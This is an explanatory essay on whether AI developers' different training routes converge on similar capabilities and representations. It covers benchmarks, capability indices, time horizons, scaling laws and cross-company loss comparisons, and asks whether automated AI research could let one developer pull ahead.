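# Do different ways of training AI converge on the same capabilities, and what could a large lead produce?

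## What convergence and a lead mean, and how each is measured

Convergence is the claim that developers who train AI models in different ways end up with models that can do much the same things. The leading companies use different data, model designs and amounts of computing power, yet their best models often get similar scores on the same tests. How deep that similarity goes bears on an old worry that one developer could get far enough ahead to hand its research over to its own AI systems, and then progress so much faster that no rival could catch up. "Convergence" and "lead" can each mean several things, though, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one meaning for evidence about another.

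### How developers make a frontier model

The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached by a given date, and a frontier model is one at or near that level. Developers make frontier models in two stages.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers take a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters), and run a very large body of text through it, split into tokens (words and pieces of words). The network predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the parameters so that the network would have given the correct tokens a higher probability. Developers usually measure performance by the loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average of −log p over a text held back from training, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A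 lower loss is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other techniques in modern AI merely harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

A raw predictor only continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. In post-training, developers make it useful by showing it examples of good answers and by applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. Models learn to write code and solve science problems at this stage. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the pretraining loss does not reflect this learning at all.

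Models with almost the same loss can differ widely in ability. According to a Chinese news report on Kaplan's figures, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for overall ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1. Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because it changes with the data set and with how text is cut into tokens, as the blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

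A training route is the full set of choices behind a model: the data, the network design, the training objective, the computing power, and the later tuning. Routes can be alike for much of training and then diverge. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal pretraining losses in the same set of figures, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140.

### Three claims that go by one name

Convergence of representations is the claim that separately trained models develop similar internal representations. A network turns each word or picture it processes into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and things it treats as alike get similar lists. If the claim is right, the list for "dog" is closer to the list for "wolf" than to the list for "teapot" in all of the models. Convergence of abilities is the claim that models trained in different ways succeed and fail at similar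 tasks, judging only by their outputs. Convergence of developers is the claim that no company gets far ahead of the others for long.

None of these guarantees another. For example, two systems can have the same abilities but different representations, or the reverse. A program that multiplies by looking up answers in a stored table gives the same answers as one that works digit by digit, but the two have nothing in common internally. If only one of two copies of a pretrained model goes through reinforcement learning on programming problems, the copies would probably still share most of their internal structure, but only one would be good at programming.

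Converging on the same abilities is also different from being level. A company that repeated a rival's route exactly, two years late, would produce models with the same abilities in the same order and would remain two years behind. Companies can also be level overall but have different strengths. In Epoch AI's scores for 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the June version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 146.4 and 146.2, practically a tie. Yet Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding test than its overall level would predict. On a test that involves images, they found that several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

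A company with a hundredth of its rival's chips might train a network that represents the world in the same way, but in much less detail, and be far behind. Two companies that trade first place every month might have networks whose internal representations have nothing in common.

Only convergence of developers bears directly on whether one of them could pull away. The other two matter because they could cause developers to converge. If any sensible route leads to the same abilities, a rival does not need the leader's secrets to reach them.

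### Putting capability on one scale

Capability means what a model can do, as measured on tasks, when properly prompted and equipped. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Every benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty. For example, Ho and colleagues note that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. On an easy benchmark, two strong models would both score near 100%.

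Their remedy is to estimate the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together, with a formula from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope specific to the benchmark. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%, and α sets how quickly the score changes around that point.

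A computer estimates C, D and α from benchmark scores alone, by searching for the values that best reproduce them. The paper uses 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The method works because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, so a low score on one can be evidence that the benchmark is hard rather than that the model is weak. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the scores don't determine where the scale begins. Epoch AI therefore fixes two models by hand, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, and there is no maximum.

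In an example from Epoch AI, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. Take a model with an ECI of 150, which is 4.6 points above both:

- On WeirdML, 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.368, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.368)) gives an expected score of 59%.
- On ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966, which gives 72%.

A model with an index of 140 would score 39% on WeirdML and about 25% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI, so a jump in a benchmark score is hard to interpret without knowing how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with the index. The benchmark's difficulty matters just as much. GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, has an index of about 142. In Epoch AI's data, it scores 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath.

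The formula treats capability as a single number, though Ho and colleagues write that this "is of course not the case". The simplification still works better than one might expect. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for most of the variation between models. One general component captured about half of that variation. Models scored high on a much weaker component if they were good at multi-step work with tools but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers were all Claude models.

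The general component may reflect a single underlying ability that drives performance on everything, or it may reflect developers working on everything at once because their customers want it. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. The essay treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate abilities, each needing its own investment. This ambiguity complicates claims about convergence, because if customer demand is the explanation, similar scores would partly reflect the market and only partly reflect how learning works.

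The index can also give a low score to a specialized model that is excellent in its own field. Because the choice of benchmarks affects the score, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers separate scores for areas such as software engineering and mathematics. Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units in the way that the Celsius scale does. If that is right, a model at 150 is still better than one at 145, but a five-point gain may not be the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

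### The time horizon

AI ability can also be measured in hours, which are easier to picture than index points. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, an organization that tests AI models, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes half the time. The researchers collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes a person three seconds, while speeding up a program for testing financial trades by writing custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours. The researchers timed human experts, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's successes, using human time as the measure of difficulty. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

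The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish much faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so a model's chance of success on any one of them may be higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

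The estimates are rough. In a note from METR (2026), one of the original authors gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of four hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over 20, and insists that readers take the interval seriously. When METR (2026) revised its tasks and testing software, the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. In May 2026 METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities that matter for AI research as harder to measure, too.

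Horizons also depend on the kind of work. For tasks that require operating a computer by sight, they were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents had a success rate of 46% on its own research tasks of two to four hours, and 35% on those of four to eight hours. That would imply a horizon of perhaps two or three hours on such work.

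Still, the time horizon and the index agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Each additional index point therefore multiplies the horizon by roughly the same factor.

### Calendar lead and capability gap

A calendar lead is the number of months a rival takes to reach the leader's current level. A capability gap is how much more the leader's model can do than the rival's on the same day.

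Epoch AI's scores for 2025 illustrate both a calendar lead and a capability gap. OpenAI released o3 on April 16, with an ECI of 146.8. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, with a score of 145.1, which matches o3's within the margins of error. OpenAI's calendar lead over Moonshot in April was therefore a little under seven months. Google then advanced the frontier on November 18 with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0. The capability gap between that model and Kimi K2 Thinking was 8.9 points.

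The gap in points roughly equals the rate at which the frontier rises multiplied by the lead in time. The frontier rose 7.2 points in the seven months between o3 and Gemini 3 Pro. If it had risen twice as fast, a company seven months behind would have faced about twice the gap.

A calendar lead also can't be observed until the rival catches up. A quoted current lead is usually the age of the older frontier model that the rival's newest one matches, which is a good guide only if the pace holds. Comparing only public releases can also miss part of the lead. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the internal Anthropic data METR examined in 2026 included three unreleased models better than any the public had seen.

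### The argument in steps

The case that a developer with a large lead could set off an explosion of capability runs as follows.

1. Different training routes either converge on the same capabilities or they do not. If they do not, one developer may have a route to abilities that the others cannot reach by theirs.
2. Leads between developers either stay small or grow. Converging routes favor small leads, but a rival that knows exactly what to do may still lack the chips to do it.
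3. AI research becomes automated, so that each generation of models does more of the work of producing the next. The name for this is recursive self-improvement.
4. The developer in front at that point speeds up before anyone else does, and pulls away.

The automation of research has begun but is far from complete. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside evidence. As Rodriguez reports it, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the speed-up came from the company's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. OpenAI says people remain central to its research.

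Without automated research, a large lead is like those that companies in other industries have held and lost. Convergence, even in all three senses, does not rule out an explosion in capability. If every leading developer automated its research within a few months of the others, all of them would accelerate, and capability could explode across the industry while the leads, measured in calendar time, stayed as short as before. The gaps in capability could still grow, because at ten times the present speed, a three-month lead would be worth 30 months of progress at today's pace.

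## Why different training methods can reach the same prediction skill and the same abilities

Developers whose methods otherwise differ still pretrain their networks on the same task, predicting text that people wrote, and much of that text comes from the same places, such as the public web and published code. The usual explanation for converging abilities is that, on this shared task, any sensible method lowers the loss as the network and the data grow, and a model's abilities depend mostly on how low its loss is. The evidence for the first claim is strong. The second holds well for models trained on the same data, but much less well for models trained on different data.

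### One target for every predictor

At any point in a text, several tokens could come next, some more likely than others. Call their true probabilities P and the model's probabilities Q. The model's average loss then has two parts:

loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy, the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when the two are identical. If a text reports fair coin tosses, the lowest possible average loss on the word "heads" or "tails" is ln 2, or 0.69. A model that always gives heads a probability of 80% would average 0.92, and the difference of about 0.22 is the divergence.

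Training on the same text pulls every network toward the same probabilities, whatever its design. Two models with losses very close to the entropy of the text, the lowest average loss possible, would have to make almost identical predictions. Nobody knows how close today's models are, so two models with equal losses could still make different errors.

Learning to predict text leads to abilities because text records the results of many skills. A model that can multiply will better predict the number after "37 × 12 =", and a model that can follow an argument will better predict the last line of a proof. Training strongly tends to produce a skill early if it helps with a lot of text, while skills that rarely help should come later. Developers who train on similar mixtures of text should therefore see similar abilities appear in a similar order. This argument is plausible but unproven, since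 the equation above does not determine which skill a network will acquire from a given fall in loss.

### How loss falls with size and data

Loss falls smoothly enough that developers can predict it before they pay for a large training run. The standard formula, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, is:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the model's loss on text held back from training.
- N is the number of parameters in the network.
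- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the irreducible loss, which is the entropy from the previous equation.
- A and B are constants for how much extra loss comes from having a limited network and limited data.
- α and β are exponents for how quickly that extra loss shrinks as N and D grow.

Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from many smaller training runs. If β is one-third, doubling the data multiplies the data term by 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79. Halving the term takes eight times as much data, and halving it again takes another eightfold increase. A smaller network trained on more text can also reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less.

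A better network design or a cleaner data set can reduce the computing power needed to reach a given loss, and developers compete hard over these savings. It matters for convergence whether such choices change only the computing power needed or also how fast loss falls as training grows.

One of these choices is the optimizer, the rule that turns a network's errors into adjustments to its parameters. *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling* (Lee, Basil and colleagues, 2026) compared seven optimizers, including plain gradient descent, Adam (the usual choice for language models) and the newer Muon. It tested them on a toy version of a language model's final layer, a single-layer network that took in 32 numbers, chose among 128 possible outputs and learned to copy the choices of a fixed "teacher" network.

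The loss in this toy model has two parts. One shrinks as the network's weights grow and its predictions become more confident. The other comes from the weights being misaligned with the teacher's. Under plain gradient descent, both parts fell roughly as the number of training steps to the power −1/3. Under Adam, the confidence part fell faster, with an exponent of −0.48, while the misalignment part hardly fell, with an exponent of −0.08. Across all seven optimizers, twice the confidence exponent plus the misalignment exponent came to about −1, so an optimizer that reduces one part faster reduces the other more slowly.

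Developers also choose the learning rate, the size of each adjustment. A higher rate reduces the confidence part and increases the misalignment part, so the best rate balances the two. When Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size for each amount of data D, the lowest achievable loss fell as D^(−1/3) with every optimizer. The measured exponent was 0.341 for both plain gradient descent and Adam, although the optimizer changed how fast the network learned per step.

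A one-layer network that copies a teacher is much simpler than a frontier model, though the one-third exponent is close to those measured in real language models. If the result also holds for frontier models, a better optimizer lowers B in the scaling law but doesn't change β. That can still be worth a lot of money, because with β at one-third, a 10% cut in B lets a developer reach the same data term with 27% less data. But the saving stays at 27% however large the training run gets, so it would not by itself let one developer keep widening its lead.

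### Testing whether equal loss means equal ability

The link from loss to ability is harder to establish. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested it by measuring the same models on several kinds of text. The paper examined whether a model's loss on general web text predicts its loss on exam questions, and whether that relationship depends on how the model was built.

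They took more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are snapshots of models at different points in training. For each combination of design and data, they fitted a curve of this form:

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x is the model's loss on one data set, such as general web text, and L_y is its loss on another, such as exam questions. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models with that pretraining data can reach on each. K and κ are fitted constants that set the curve's height and bend. For exam questions and other tests, the researchers measured the model's loss on the correct answer, given the question.

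A better model is further along its curve. The researchers then changed one feature of training at a time and retrained from scratch. If the new checkpoints fell on the old curve, the feature affected only how far along it a model got. A new curve meant that the feature had changed how capable a model was at a given loss.

Only the pretraining data moved the curve much. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, generally made little difference. The size of the network, the length of text it processed at once and the optimizer settings made almost none. More surprisingly, the choice between Llama and Mamba also made almost no difference. Llama is a transformer, which can access every earlier token separately. Mamba is a state-space model, which compresses all the earlier text into a fixed-size memory. The table gives losses for models of about 420 million parameters after roughly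 eight billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu is a set of educational web pages, C4 is a broader collection of web pages, and The Pile is a mixture of sources, here without its copyrighted parts. MMLU is a set of exam questions on many subjects.

| Training data | Design | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test answers | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
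| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

Switching between Llama and Mamba changed the average test loss by at most 0.16. Switching the Mamba model's training data from FineWeb-Edu to C4 raised the average test loss by 0.87 but hardly changed the loss on general text. The models trained on The Pile had the lowest loss on general text but did much worse on the tests than those trained on FineWeb-Edu.

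Different data gave the models different strengths. The C4 models had slightly lower losses than the FineWeb-Edu models on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations, but far higher losses on MMLU.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that models with different designs will perform about equally on other tasks if they train on the same data and reach similar losses. This supports convergence between developers only as far as their training data overlap. Developers all draw on the public web, but each filters it differently and adds material that the others lack. Even removing duplicates from The Pile slightly shifted the curve relating loss to performance on other tasks. A developer who wanted abilities that its rivals could not easily match would do better to look for unusual data than to change the network's design.

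The experiments were limited in model size and training method. Microsoft's latest base model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 6,000 times as many as the models in the table. The researchers found no effect of size within the range they tested, which is some evidence, but not proof, that size doesn't matter beyond it. They also used only conventional training methods, and they point to a possible exception. Saunshi and colleagues (2024) started with a shallow network and added layers during training, using the existing layers to set up the new ones. This changed how loss translated into accuracy.

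### Abilities that average loss can miss

Benchmarks usually count correct answers, and two models with the same loss on the correct answers can get different numbers of them right. Suppose two models each give the correct option in a multiple-choice question a probability of 30%. One gives 35% to a single wrong option, so it answers incorrectly. The other spreads the remaining 70% over many continuations, none above 20%, so it answers correctly. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that each step in converting probabilities to benchmark scores weakens the statistical relationship between performance and scale. This is partly a flaw in the scoring, so a surprising jump on a benchmark need not reflect a sudden change in the model.

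*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a model with lower loss can be less accurate. Loss depends on how much probability a model gives to the right answers, while accuracy depends only on how many it gets right. For example, two models might answer the same ten questions, each with two options. Model A gives the right option 60% probability on nine questions and 40% on the tenth. Model B gives it 95% on eight questions and 30% on the other two. Model A gets nine right with an average loss of 0.55, while Model B gets eight right with an average loss of 0.28.

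Some differences between designs also barely affect the average prediction score because the situations where they matter are rare in ordinary text. In *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that models can represent the world in similar ways without having the same abilities. Their main example is exact recall over a very long text. A design like Mamba's has to fit everything it has read into a fixed number of bits. A memory of 64 numbers at 16 bits each holds 1,024 bits, enough for about 100 unrelated facts of ten bits each. A model with that memory cannot recall a thousand such facts exactly, however well it represents the subject.

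In one small experiment, Chen and colleagues found that a network with a memory of 64 numbers failed at exact retrieval 99.4% of the time. Adding one layer that could look back over the whole text cut the error rate to zero, but the layer also gave the network more memory, so the comparison was not between equal budgets. The argument also does not cover models that can use tools or write out their reasoning. It still limits what the comparison of Llama and Mamba can establish, because the longest texts in the context-length tests in *LLMs on the Line* had 3,076 tokens, and long-range recall matters most in much longer texts. Chen and colleagues also conjecture that the industry will converge on hybrids that combine both kinds of memory.

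### OpenAI's loss figures

If loss measured intelligence well, it would be a natural way to compare developers. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed comparing them this way and published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on data from OpenAI's own codebase. The table lists the levels Pachocki singled out. The middle column assumes natural logarithms and gives the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a predictor just as uncertain.

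| Loss | Equally likely tokens | Abilities at that level |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Not yet known |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, possibly including ones that nobody is testing for. Loss fell by less than a quarter of a point between the first ChatGPT and models that can do original mathematics. But Pachocki accepts that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The thresholds describe one company's history, and that company was improving everything else at the same time. thezvi objects that a fall in loss can coincide with a leap in mathematics without causing it.

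The biggest weakness of loss as a measure of capability is that it misses gains from reasoning. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, adds greatly to what a model can do without reducing its loss. The equal losses of GPT-4o and o1 were one sign of this. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that OpenAI's o3 also had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o but a capability score of 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. thezvi notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in that time therefore did not show up in the loss.

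If later training merely harnesses what pretraining produced, as Pachocki holds, then GPT-4's loss of 0.91 made reasoning models possible. This may well be right, but it is hard to test, because whenever a model gains an ability without a fall in loss, a defender can reply that the ability was already latent. A more cautious reading is that a low loss makes abilities easier to obtain, so developers can partly make up for a weaker base model with more reinforcement learning. Anthropic evidently thinks so, since Lorica reports that it warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning.

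No model can reach a loss of zero on real code, and Pachocki does not know the lowest possible loss, or floor. The same fall in loss could therefore be a small improvement or a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that loss above the floor shrinks as the cube root of the effective amount of training data. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would then take 1.7 times as much data if the floor were zero, 3.9 times as much if it were 0.5, and 7.3 times as much if it were 0.6. Near the floor, models with almost the same loss could differ greatly in ability.

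### The sudden fall in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's losses fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. thezvi, who reports the objection, doubts it but thinks it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

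A change of tokenizer may have distorted the curve. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for the switch. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code equally well would have the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its average loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 1.01. An uncorrected switch would have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the early part of the curve look too flat. It would not produce a steep fall two years later unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

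The choice of test data is a more serious worry. In a footnote, Pachocki says that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models trained on. A code test could also overstate the progress of recent models. If OpenAI has been training on a larger share of code, or on code more like its own, the loss on this test would fall faster than the loss on text in general. The published figures do not show whether that happened. The floor cannot explain the acceleration, because it should make progress look slower as losses approach it.

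The fall may also be real and have a mundane explanation. The commenter gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may therefore have had a backlog of better methods and unused computing power that it could apply in quick succession. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. If the backlog explains most of the fall, the pace of 2026 may not last.

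### Comparing losses between companies

The most important question for convergence is whether separate companies reach the same loss. Companies' loss figures are seldom comparable, but Microsoft and OpenAI use the same tokenizer, and Microsoft ran its base model, MAI-Base-2, on OpenAI's test set with OpenAI's permission. thezvi reports that Microsoft's model had a loss of 0.819, which Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, described as in the same ballpark as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

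Microsoft did the pretraining itself. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that it took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia processors. The network is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each input, here 80 billion of 2.8 trillion. So Microsoft, with its own training run, reached a level of prediction that OpenAI had already reached.

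This is good evidence that OpenAI's results do not depend on something only OpenAI can do. It is weaker evidence that independent routes converge, because Microsoft's route was not fully independent. According to Exame, Microsoft is a shareholder in OpenAI and holds a license to the intellectual property in OpenAI's models and products until 2032. The result also covers only one kind of text, which OpenAI's programmers wrote, and models with equal losses on that text could still differ in ability because they were trained on different data.

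A comparison that included Google and Anthropic would be more informative. Suleyman suggests measuring bits per byte, which divides total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens, so the tokenizer matters much less. *LLMs on the Line* used the same measure to compare tokenizers. The companies would also need to agree on test data that none of them had written or trained on.

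## Whether separately trained models represent the world alike

Researchers have compared separately trained networks' internal representations directly, because losses and test scores cannot show whether the networks represent the world alike. They have found real similarity, especially between models trained on the same kind of data. But their conclusions about whether it extends to fine detail, and whether it grows as models improve, depend heavily on how they measure it.

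### Comparing two sets of internal numbers

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers from the layer before into a new list, often several thousand numbers long, and the new list is the input's representation at that layer. Comparing two networks' lists number by number makes no sense, because the lists may differ in length, and the 500th number in one has no particular connection to the 500th in the other.

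Researchers feed the same items into two networks and check whether both place the same ones close together. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky calls this "measuring the similarity of similarities".

The simplest measure is mutual nearest neighbors. For each item, researchers list its k nearest neighbors in each network and work out what share of them the two lists have in common. The score is the average over all n items:

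overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbors of item i in network A, and N_B(i) is the corresponding set for network B. In a toy example, each network represents an item with one number, its position on a line, and k is 2.

| Item | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0 | 6 | dog, cat | dog, jellyfish | 1/2 |
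| Dog | 1 | 4 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 |
| Cat | 2.5 | 3 | dog, wolf | dog, teapot | 1/2 |
| Jellyfish | 6 | 8.5 | cat, dog | wolf, dog | 1/2 |
| Teapot | 13 | 1 | jellyfish, cat | cat, dog | 1/2 |

The overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. Network A seems to sort by biological kinship, while network B puts household things at one end and wild ones at the other.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also takes into account how similar the items are, not just which are closest. For each network, researchers fill in a table K with one entry for every pair of items. The entry is the inner product of the two representations, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. They then center the table by subtracting its row and column averages, which removes whatever all the items share. With K̄ for the centered table, the formula is:

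CKA = ⟨K̄_A, K̄_B⟩ / (‖K̄_A‖ · ‖K̄_B‖)

The numerator multiplies the matching entries of the two tables and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of the tables' overall sizes, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means the tables are the same except for scale. Rotating all of a network's representations together, or enlarging them all by the same factor, does not change the score. In the toy example, CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns of positions, which is 0.18.

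### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) began the current debate. It proposed that neural networks trained on different data, with different objectives, and even on different kinds of data such as text and images, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, text and images are the shadows, and the networks come to represent the world that produced them.

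One study compared 78 vision models with different designs, objectives and training data. It grouped them by how many of a standard set of vision tasks they could do, then measured how similarly the models within each group represented photographs of places. The more capable models had more similar representations.

Huh and colleagues also tested vision models against language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They compared each picture's nearest neighbors in a vision model with its caption's nearest neighbors in a language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors overlapped with those of the vision models. This is a stronger test than comparing two language models, because models that learn from the same text may just pick up the same quirks. But the highest overlap was only 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open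 whether that was strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with major differences unexplained.

They suggested three pressures toward convergence:

- **Many tasks.** Fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so a network that has to do more has fewer ways to do it.
- **Larger capacity.** If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it, whatever its design. Small networks may settle on different approximations.
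- **A bias toward simple solutions.** A large network could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple fits, and there are fewer of those.

All three should be strong at the frontier, where developers train very large networks to do a wide range of tasks. They may not apply to a specialized system, such as one that only predicts protein structures, which may do better with shortcuts specific to its task. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge another possible explanation, that researchers keep building similar systems because they share tastes and hardware.

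They also proved convergence in an idealized world, in which every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one caption. The network in this proof learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time or came from random moments. Its best possible representation f satisfies:

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] + c

P(a, b) is how often observations a and b occur together, P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs, and c is a constant. If two events each occur 1% of the time and occur together 0.1% of the time, they occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, and the natural logarithm of ten is about 2.3. In this world, captions occur together exactly as often as the events they describe, and so do pictures. A network trained only on captions and another trained only on pictures would therefore learn the same table of similarities.

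The proof depends on the one-to-one match, which real data lacks. For example, no picture conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", and captions always leave out some of what a photograph shows. Huh and colleagues expected these differences to limit how similar the representations can become, but they did not know whether the limit would matter in practice.

Even a perfect match between networks' representations would not show that the networks had recovered reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies an old problem from the philosophy of mind. If a horse in poor light sets off the same internal state as a dog, something more than correlation has to explain why the state stands for "dog" and not for "dog or badly lit horse". Similarity scores only compare patterns of correlation, so they fit the more modest claim that networks trained on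 large data sets develop similar useful structures. Whether rival developers' models converge depends only on that claim.

### How much similarity comes from chance

Two networks with nothing in common still get a similarity score above zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that this chance score depends on the size of the networks, which is a serious problem for a claim that networks become more alike as they grow.

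For neighbor overlap, the chance level is k/(n − 1), which does not depend on the size of the network. In the toy example it is 2/4, or 0.5, so the overlap of 0.6 was barely better than chance. With the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and ten neighbors each, it is 10/1,023, or just under 0.01. The 0.16 that Huh and colleagues found is about 16 times that level, although it looks small.

For CKA, the chance level rises with the width of the network, meaning how many numbers make up each representation. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives this level as √(d_A · d_B)/(n − 1), where n is the number of items and d_A and d_B are the effective numbers of directions in which each network's representations vary. In the toy example this is 1/4, so the CKA of 0.18 was below chance. With 1,024 items, unrelated representations would score about 0.10 on average if each network had 100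 effective directions, and 0.39 if each had 400. A wider network can therefore look more similar to others without having learned anything in common with them.

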